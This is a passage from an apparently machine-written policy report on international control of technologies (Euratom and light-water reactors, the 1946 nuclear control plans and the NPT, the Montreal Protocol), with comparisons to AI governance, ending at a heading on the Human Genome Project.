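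To qualify, a reactor had to be of a type whose development had been "carried to an advanced stage in the United States". The agreement did not specify light water, but a 1958 progress report published by the U.S. Department of State referred to "U.S.-type enriched fueled reactors of proven design". The joint research money was also for the chosen types. The fuel was probably as important as the credit, because the lack of enriched uranium had pushed Europeans towards other reactors.

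The programme produced only three plants. According to a later American report, also published by the U.S. Department of State, a coal surplus and newly discovered energy reserves had made nuclear power less urgent in Europe. Di Nucci nevertheless considers the programme very significant, because American manufacturers who took part had to license their designs to European firms or set up subsidiaries in Europe. The French company Framatome made its licensing agreements with Westinghouse in 1958, while the French state was still committed to gas-graphite. When France changed course in 1969, a French company already held a licence for the American design.

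Light-water reactors would probably have reached Europe without Euratom, though perhaps some years later. The United States was already signing agreements with individual countries, and American companies began offering very low prices in the 1960s. In 1963 General Electric promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour from a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, 60 percent below the figure the Atomic Energy Commission had given a year earlier. According to Vine, utilities ordered 75 nuclear plants within four years of the announcement. General Electric and Westinghouse sold the first of these large plants at fixed prices and together lost more than $1 billion on them.

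Britain, which was outside Euratom, gives a rough comparison. It kept to gas-cooled graphite reactors until 1979, ten years longer than France. The difference can't all be due to Euratom, because Britain had also committed to a second generation of gas-cooled reactors. Membership also didn't guarantee a switch, since France built gas-graphite plants for a decade after joining. The joint programme therefore seems to have brought an earlier start and a set of licences, while most of the later sales seem to have been due to American prices and fuel.

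Cowan writes that the two markets also reinforced each other. American utilities took Europe's willingness to give up gas-graphite as a sign that light water was good, and Europeans drew the same conclusion from the rush of American orders. Neither group had much experience to go on. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had been running for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) finds that utilities had ordered most of today's American plants before anyone knew what the first commercial ones cost to build and run.

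Euratom also supported alternatives to light water. A briefing paper from the U.S. Department of State lists contributions to Dragon, an experimental gas-cooled reactor, and work with Canada on heavy water. But these alternatives received money for research, whereas American light-water reactors also had credit and fuel for full-size power stations. In Arthur's model, a design builds its lead through purchases. An international programme can therefore support research on several designs while helping to shut all but one out of the market.

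### Whether light water was the wrong choice

Cowan suspected that light-water reactors had beaten a better design. His evidence included load factors, which measure a reactor's output as a share of what it would produce running constantly at full power. Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors averaged 73 percent and light-water reactors 63 percent. At those averages, a heavy-water plant would produce about 16 percent more than a light-water plant of the same size. A cost comparison between the heavy-water station at Pickering, Ontario, and the light-water station at Zion, Illinois, also favoured heavy water.

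This evidence is suggestive at best. The load factors are not adjusted for differences in national regulation, and Cowan noted that light water looks much better if each country is given equal weight, because Belgium and Sweden ran their plants extremely well. The Pickering comparison involves only two stations, in different countries. American light-water plants also performed much better from the 1990s, which suggests that management explains much of their poorer earlier record.

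Cowan accepted that nobody can prove light water inferior. He defined the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the one to survive. Testing this would require knowing how good heavy-water or gas-cooled reactors would have become with the decades of investment that light water received. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor shows how much a judgment can depend on when it is made. Di Nucci calls the programme a technological and commercial disaster, but Cowan observed that since the mid-1980s these reactors had looked more reliable than other types.

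Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), attacked claims of this kind and listed nuclear plants among the supposed accidents of history. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people come to regret the choice, though they could not have known better when they made it. In the third, people fail to take a better option that is known and achievable. They argued that only the third is a real market failure, and that no one had convincingly documented a case of it.

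They expected such failures to be rare because the owner of a technology that will prove better can pay early buyers to choose it. Suppose the first buyer would get 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B becomes the better of the two once many people use it. B's owner can pay the first buyer 7 to choose B and recover the money from later buyers. They also showed that the video format VHS overtook Betamax, despite Betamax's two-year lead, because VHS could record for longer. They replied that no one can refute the claim that a technology might have improved with more investment, or support it with a real example.

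Their objection weakens the strongest reading of the nuclear case. Stern's figures suggest that nobody in the 1950s could tell which reactor would be cheapest, so the choice of light water looks like path dependence of the second degree at most. But Liebowitz and Margolis were writing about private markets. Their later encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, accepts that less is known about choices made outside such markets, and that poor outcomes may last a long time where the state or the military controls the proceeds. The American government paid for nearly all the early research, owned the enriched uranium and, according to Cowan, subsidised only reactor types tested in the United States. General Electric and Westinghouse did pay early buyers to choose their product, as the theory predicts, but their design was already ahead. To compete, a Canadian or British rival would have needed a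 similar sum and the backing of a much larger treasury than its own.

Institutions can change a technology's path without leading to a worse design. Even if heavy water reactors would have been just as good as light water ones, the navy and the programmes that followed still influenced which reactor most of the world uses, what fuel it needs and which countries can supply that fuel.

### What countries are building now

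Light water's share of new construction is higher than its share in Cowan's day, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* (2025) counted 62 reactors under construction in December 2025, of which 57, or 92 percent, were light-water. The other five were four fast reactors, which use no moderator, and one heavy-water reactor. By July 2026 the total had risen to 77, including 37 in China, according to the IAEA's *Under Construction* (2026). Many of the small reactors that companies promote as a fresh start also use light water, including the one Canada began building at Darlington in June 2026.

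American companies have lost their lead in selling reactors. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* finds that 94 percent of the reactors started in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. Most of these are pressurised-water reactors, part of the family of designs that the United States promoted and that has now lasted some seventy years.

John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, considers three ways out of the lock-in: a crisis in the existing technology, a change in regulation and a niche market. He expects little from a crisis, because people who lose confidence in light-water reactors are more likely to give up nuclear power than to try another design. Regulation can itself be an obstacle, because the licensing rules developed alongside light-water reactors. A niche, such as heat for industry, would let engineers gain experience with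 a new design before it had to compete on the price of electricity.

A few governments are now paying for alternatives. India's 500-megawatt fast breeder achieved its first self-sustaining chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to the Japanese industry body JAIF (2026). China has run two small gas-cooled reactors at Shidao Bay since December 2023, and they supply both heat and electricity. It began building a 600-megawatt successor at Xuwei on 6 November 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*. JAIF reports that China is also building two large pressurised-water reactors on the same site.

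## The attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control

The materials that fuel a reactor can also make a bomb, so governments were arguing over who should control them years before the first nuclear power station opened. In August 1945 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, used them to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The following January the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to control the technology, but its members were deadlocked within a year. A second, narrower attempt produced the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and both still exist. Barnett et al. treat nuclear weapons as the real test of whether people can forgo a decisive technology.

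### A plan to own the dangerous parts

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. At first the consultants expected only to list options and their faults, but after about a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. The result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is commonly known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

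The consultants thought inspection alone could not enforce the obvious plan, which was to let every country develop atomic energy if it promised not to make bombs. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), written for the US Congress, traces their reasons. The steps that lead to a power station and to a bomb are largely the same, so inspectors would have to watch everything from the mine to the finished fuel and then guess what the owners meant to do with it. They would need to know as much as the scientists they were checking, and able scientists would not want to spend their careers as police. Large numbers of foreign inspectors would annoy their hosts, Americans included. Countries would also remain rivals, and each would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

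Under the consultants' plan, an Atomic Development Authority belonging to the United Nations would own every uranium and thorium mine and run every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors would then seldom need to judge a country's intentions, because having its own uranium mine would already break the rules. Since mining is an early step, other governments would discover the violation long before the country could build a bomb. The authority would do its own research, even on explosives, to stay ahead of any country that cheated and to attract good scientists. It would also spread its plants among countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and every government seized the plants on its own soil, no country would gain a large advantage.

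Under the plan, countries could keep power stations, under licence, if they used "denatured" fuel that was hard to turn into a bomb. In 1946 people believed this was possible, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that it was not. The plan also relied on uranium being rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it than expected, and *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) concludes that controlling the mines was no longer workable. Two of the plan's technical assumptions therefore failed within about ten years. An authority with its own laboratories might have noticed and adapted, but its members would have had to renegotiate the treaty in the middle of the Cold War, which is a severe form of Collingridge's dilemma.

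*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the United States give up its lead in stages, starting with scientific information and ending with its bombs, but set no date for the last step. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could build a bomb in five. Many Americans feared giving away a secret. The report answered that the American monopoly would "inevitably disappear" and that international control would merely hasten this.

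### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of the plan. Mining executives had told him that international ownership of mines would cause trouble over wages and management, and he reduced the authority's power over them from ownership to a vaguer "dominion". He also wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different one.

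| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants and supervises mines | Each country keeps its own |
| Cheating | An illegal mine or plant gives other countries early warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country punishes violations under its own law, and the veto stays |
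| American bombs | The United States hands them over at the end, with no date | The United States gives them up once control is working | The United States destroys them within three months |

Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's own secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium supplies and its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition. Inspectors might also find targets for American bombers. A Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. The Americans found Gromyko's plan just as unacceptable, because it required them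 to disarm at once with no reliable way of knowing what the Soviet Union was building.

Baruch concentrated on the veto, which probably mattered least. As Acheson and others pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the only real penalty was war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop the other powers from fighting.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. The talks continued until after August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In 1945 two of the American government's leading scientific advisers had expected this to take three or four years, while Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, had guessed twenty. The test ended whatever chance of international control remained, because the plan had depended on one country having a monopoly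 to trade away. Once two countries had made bomb material, inspectors could also never be sure that neither had hidden some. The number of bombs in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### Whether the plan could have succeeded

The Soviet Union would probably have rejected the consultants' plan even without Baruch's changes. International ownership was the core of that plan, and Gromyko called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", although Baruch had, if anything, weakened it. Summerscales does write, however, that the Soviet Union was cautiously interested in the original report and rejected Baruch's version immediately.

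Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the failure. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials saw the bomb as Europe's defence against a larger Soviet army and expected to stay ahead for years. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

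Transparency conflicted with security in a way that better diplomacy could not easily have resolved. The United States needed to see enough of the Soviet Union to rule out a secret programme, but seeing that much would also have revealed where to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an arrangement that would have satisfied both sides. The order of steps posed a similar problem, because whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would be vulnerable if the other then stopped cooperating.

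Zaidi and Dafoe also list changes that might have made agreement possible, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, equal military forces on the two sides, or a Soviet Union willing to be the junior power. A better-drafted plan would not have brought about any of these. They acknowledge that this is a single case, and that historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Their conclusion is persuasive for 1946 but less so for 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt, without success, to approach the Soviet Union before anyone had a bomb. Stalin might still have refused, since Soviet scientists resumed their own nuclear research that year.

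### A narrower bargain

The second attempt left existing bombs in place and aimed to stop more countries from acquiring their own. The IAEA, which grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, is a weaker version of the authority the consultants wanted. It mainly inspects plants that others own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to work towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspection, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* quotes Argentine critics who called this arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed". Any member can leave the treaty with three months' notice.

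Inspectors rely heavily on bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 40. It should have 110 left. Inspectors measure what is there, and the operator has to explain any shortfall larger than the likely measurement error. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved fuel. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture, and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is ready for weapons use. This is practical at a small plant. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, ten times the amount inspectors are looking for. There, they have to depend more on cameras and on instruments inside the plant.

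Accounts of nuclear material also can't reveal a plant that nobody has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional protocol, and countries that accept it provide more information and allow inspectors into more places. A country can still build enrichment plants legally and then leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

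*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that an agreement is helped to be viable by being able to detect a serious violation, detecting it in time, and responding to it. The IAEA can do only the first two, and governments have to do the third. The consultants of 1946 were right to worry about relying on inspection, but they were too pessimistic about what it could do at known plants. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and only North Korea has left the treaty.

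### How much the treaty changed

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, North Korea, and three that never joined the treaty (India, Pakistan and Israel). The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and gave his figure as a warning of what might happen if governments did nothing.

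Simply comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with non-members is also misleading, because countries choose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* divides members into those that never wanted nuclear weapons, those that wanted them but joined under pressure, and those where a later government regretted joining. The treaty could have restrained only the last two groups, but these countries have every reason to look like the first group, and researchers can't separate them using the data. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

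Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate case and used its measured characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then compared members with non-members that had very similar characteristics and estimates. The chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. If the matched countries were otherwise alike, joining the treaty cut the chance by more than four-fifths.

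The countries compared may not have been alike, because researchers can match them only on what they can measure, and a government that wants a bomb tries to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that only quite large hidden differences would reverse the direction of their result, but smaller ones could still account for part of its size. Historians also disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, and so few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two can change the findings. The study is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, but the figure of four-fifths is best treated as a rough estimate.

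The histories of individual countries suggest reasons for restraint other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but the United States had promised to defend them. South Korea began a programme in the early 1970s, gave it up under American pressure and ratified the treaty in 1975. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s, partly because the bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry around 1990, several years before either joined the treaty, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

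An ally's bomb is a partial substitute for one's own, so the alliances fit the determinist rule that restraint works where substitutes exist. The treaty still helped, because American officials could press South Korea more easily when most countries had already accepted its terms, and inspections help governments know when pressure is necessary. The treaty probably kept at least a few countries from getting the bomb, though nobody can say with confidence how many. This change in who has nuclear weapons has lasted more than fifty years, but the treaty did not prevent the great powers from building them.

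### The treaty in 2026

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years or so to review it. On 22 May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on criticising Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. In 2022 Russia had objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament, which the treaty obliges them to pursue.

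A failed conference leaves every country's obligations unchanged, whereas Iran's departure would be only the second in the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that Iranian lawmakers were trying in September to speed up a bill to leave. The debate continued in mid-November, when the state broadcaster Press TV published *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026). That month Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, but it also reaffirmed its commitment to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Soviet leaders feared in 1946 that inspectors would show an enemy where to strike. Attacks on inspected sites make that fear more reasonable for every other country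 deciding how much to disclose.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Summerscales quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, who asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" People who want an atomic agency for AI make a similar comparison, and parts of it are useful. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on a decisive weapon and officially proposed giving it up, which shows that proposals that seem naive in ordinary times can become policy after a shock. AI inspectors would also face the consultants' problem of judging intentions, because the same model may help to design a medicine or a weapon. A rival that inspected a data centre closely enough to know what was happening inside might also learn how to copy or sabotage the work.

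Verification would be harder for AI, because there is no material as easy to track as uranium. A bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large plants that are hard to build can produce. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, which few companies can make. But those companies sell huge numbers of chips for ordinary business, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. A finished model is a file, so a thief can copy it without leaving anything missing for inspectors to notice. The history of uranium is a warning, because the 1946 plan relied on uranium staying scarce and it did not, but it is also somewhat encouraging, because inspectors later managed by concentrating on enriched uranium and plutonium, which remained hard to make.

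Governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies lead the development of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe expected in 2021 that these companies would keep advancing the science whatever governments did. This may exaggerate the companies' independence, since a government can license a company or restrict its supply of chips. But the companies would certainly lobby. Mining executives helped weaken the 1946 plan even though nuclear energy had almost no commercial value then, whereas AI already earns money across the economy.

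Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. That makes a limit easier to accept. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful to a military or an economy. If there is no such point, the leading country would give up more by stopping, and countries behind it would have stronger grounds than Argentina had for refusing a treaty that kept them behind.

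## The ozone treaty and the search for substitutes

Every country in the world has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it eventually imposes the same bans on all its members, including the powerful ones. They have almost entirely abandoned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that once cooled most of the world's refrigerators. A determinist can reply that other chemicals worked just as well, so the treaty only confirmed a change that was coming anyway. The economist Eugenie Dugoua tests this reply by counting patents in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023).

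CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers first sold them in 1928 to replace coolants that were poisonous or flammable. Because they were cheap and very stable, companies later used them in spray cans, foams and solvents for cleaning microchips. Their stability also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

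The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. By the end of the decade the United States, Canada and a few European countries had banned CFCs in most spray cans, which pump sprays could replace cheaply. In 1980 American industry blocked a proposal to freeze other uses, and interest faded. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. Governments signed the treaty two years later. Researchers did not confirm that CFCs caused this "hole" until March 1988.

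### How the treaty works

The treaty schedules cuts in each country's production and consumption. In 1987 the industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, while developing countries could start ten years later.

Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. A country that stayed out could therefore lose its suppliers and its export markets. Each new member increased what the remaining countries could lose by staying out, much as each purchase in Arthur's market made the leading technology more attractive. The trade restrictions also reassured companies that competitors abroad could not take over their old business.

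In 1990 members added a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In November 2026 they agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the treaty's administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat, though almost half is unspent money from earlier years. The treaty's technical experts had estimated the need at $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* (2026).

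Panels of experts report regularly on the ozone layer and on existing replacements. Members can then speed up the cuts for a listed chemical by a decision that binds all members, without asking each parliament to ratify it, but adding a new chemical requires ratification. At meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, members turned the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out and put more chemicals on the list.

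### What companies had in 1987

Chemists knew where to look for substitutes. A good replacement needed a structure close to a CFC's but with less chlorine. CFC-12, a common coolant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Chemists had been patenting molecules of this kind since the 1930s, and HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production.

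Most of the other substitutes existed only on paper or in laboratories. Companies still had to find a cheap way to make them, test whether they were poisonous and redesign equipment to use them. Some manufacturers had started this work in the late 1970s but gave it up around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign that any government would force customers to pay the difference.

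A cap on CFCs changes that calculation by making them scarce. Dugoua cites a 1983 estimate that just holding production at its 1980 level would raise prices to between 6 and 11 times what they had been. At those prices, a substitute that costs five times as much as CFCs once did would be cheaper. But research takes years, so a company will pay for it only if it expects the cap to take effect and last.

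Substitutes were available in 1987 for some uses, and likely but unproven for others. Companies could make large early cuts through recycling and less wasteful use, and HCFC-22 was suitable for some foams. Refrigeration and air conditioning were harder, but the expected cost was tolerable even there, since a household refrigerator holds well under a kilogram of coolant. Determinists are right that nobody had to give up refrigeration, but wrong if they mean that a finished replacement was already available.

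### Patents before and after Montreal

Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and counted how many American patents and scientific articles mentioned each one every year. To account for any general growth in chemical research, she compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She picked the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were most like those of the substitutes.

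Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. Between 1988 and 1992, the average substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 percent over the earlier average of 5.4. The number of articles mentioning them rose by more than 500 percent.

This method counts a patent three times if it mentions three substitutes. Dugoua's second estimate treats all 14 substitutes as one group and counts each document once. It compares the group with a weighted mixture of pollutants, chosen to match the group's record up to 1985. By this measure the treaty more than doubled patenting, adding 84 patents a year (an increase of about 135 percent), and raised the number of articles by 177 percent. These figures are lower than those from the first method, but safer to use.

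Dugoua found that patenting of the substitutes rose gradually over several years after the treaty was signed in September 1987. If companies had made the discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market, they would have rushed to file in the first few months, before a competitor could. DuPont and Allied, the two leading companies, did file some important patents within weeks of the signing, so they had evidently already made some discoveries, but most of their patents came after 1989. Of the 566 companies that patented work on the substitutes after Montreal, 87 percent had never done so before.

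The study's comparison with other pollutants accounts for trends across the chemical industry, but not for other events that affected only CFCs, such as the scientific confirmation of March 1988. More patent data would not fix this. To check whether consumer concern might explain the increase, Dugoua looked at six substitutes with only industrial uses, and patents on almost all of them also rose sharply. But the same confirmation might have led the American government to restrict CFCs without a treaty. Her estimate also includes the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and of the national laws that put the treaty into force. The study is good evidence that the prospect of a ban redirected research, but weaker evidence that only an international agreement could have created that prospect.

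### DuPont's interest in a ban

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give more weight to business. They argue that the treaty was shaped by the ozone hole, the threat of regulation at home, and the pursuit of profit by DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs. CFCs were becoming less profitable, promising alternatives had appeared, and international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a more lucrative market.

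The threat of regulation at home was credible because a 1977 law pushed the American government to act on ozone even while the science was uncertain, as Pielke recalls in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. Rules that applied only in the United States would have put DuPont at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, so it had good reason to prefer a treaty. DuPont could also afford to lose the product. In 1986 it made about half the CFCs sold in the United States, but they brought in only 2.2 percent of its revenue.

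The order of events fits this account less well. In March 1988, six months after governments had signed the treaty, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, according to a case study by the business school INSEAD (2026). The market for substitutes also depended on the ban, since few customers would have paid several times more for a new coolant while the old one was still on sale. DuPont's interest in this market helps explain why the treaty met less resistance than it might have, but that interest existed only because governments were ready to act.

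The politics could also have turned out differently. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the outcome uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents within his own administration. Britain had opposed controls, but its presidency of the European Community ended and countries that favoured controls took over the negotiations. This looks like a governance window, and it had little to do with how far research had progressed.

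The economist Scott Barrett had a more general reason to doubt that the treaty achieved much. In a 1994 model, he showed that many countries will join and keep an environmental agreement only when cutting pollution is cheap, in which case they would have made most of the cuts anyway. Dugoua answers that the model holds costs constant. Suppose a government gains 3 from each unit of pollution cut. The first half of the cuts costs 1 per unit and the second half costs 8, so governments agree only to the first half. To comply, companies do research that lowers the cost of the second half to 2, and governments then agree to that half too. Barrett's argument may still hold for the first, cheap step, as the bans on spray cans suggest, but nobody would have predicted the second step from the initial costs.

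The treaty's record on methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, supports part of the determinist case, because a treaty can speed up the search for a substitute but can't ensure that a good one exists. Farmers found methyl bromide harder to replace, and some American strawberry growers kept using it under exemptions for more than ten years after the 2005 deadline.

### Recovery, and a mistake in the substitutes

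Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade of the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat puts the reduction so far at 99.5 percent across all the ozone-depleting substances the treaty covers. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly because the old gases stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment about every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the latest full assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

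A single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), attributes the 2026 hole to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. It quotes a NASA-affiliated scientist who estimates that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying gases were still at the peak they reached in 2000.

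Some of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because companies needed replacements for the chemicals the treaty was eliminating. The members met that October in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs too. Under this Kigali Amendment, industrial countries must reduce them by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 percent in the 2040s. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

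Even for the climate, the treaty's benefits outweighed the harm from HFCs, because CFCs also trap heat. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks, cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050. The members of the Montreal Protocol had not foreseen how much warming HFCs could cause, but they could correct the mistake, as Collingridge recommended, because they had panels to study substitutes and a procedure for adding chemicals to the treaty's list. They still needed seven years of negotiation to agree to add HFCs.

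### Few producers, but a much broader product

As with CFCs, only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so governments would not have to monitor thousands of producers. Treaty members could also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the treaty, a rough equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. But DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, whereas a company that exists to build frontier AI would lose its main business if it stopped.

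Harm from CFCs is also much easier to measure than harm from AI. Instruments on the ground and in orbit monitor the ozone layer, and anyone can sample the air to check what countries report, whereas a secret AI project emits nothing comparable. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed a persistent gap between reported emissions of one gas, HFC-23, and the amount scientists detect in the atmosphere. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, so finding the source may take time, but they know the reports are incomplete.

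The Montreal Protocol can list what it restricts by chemical formula, but AI has no such clear boundary. AI may also be harder to replace. Refrigerator owners wanted cold food and didn't care which chemical provided it, whereas Barnett and his co-authors argue that nothing can replace full automation. Governments could restrict something narrower, such as a risky way of training or deploying models, where a safer method might achieve the same result. A modest but binding limit could then lead companies to develop that method, as one did with coolants. Inspectors would need a test that distinguishes the two methods as reliably as a chemist can tell an HFC from a CFC.

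## The Human Genome Project and its rule of open data

International institutions can also influence a technology by giving data away. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, sequenced human DNA, working out the order of its roughly three billion chemical letters. Public agencies and a charity paid for the work at laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and eventually China. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed to release new data within about a day. A private company, Celera, later sold access to similar data, so researchers can compare later work on genes under the two sets of rules.

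### The Bermuda Principles

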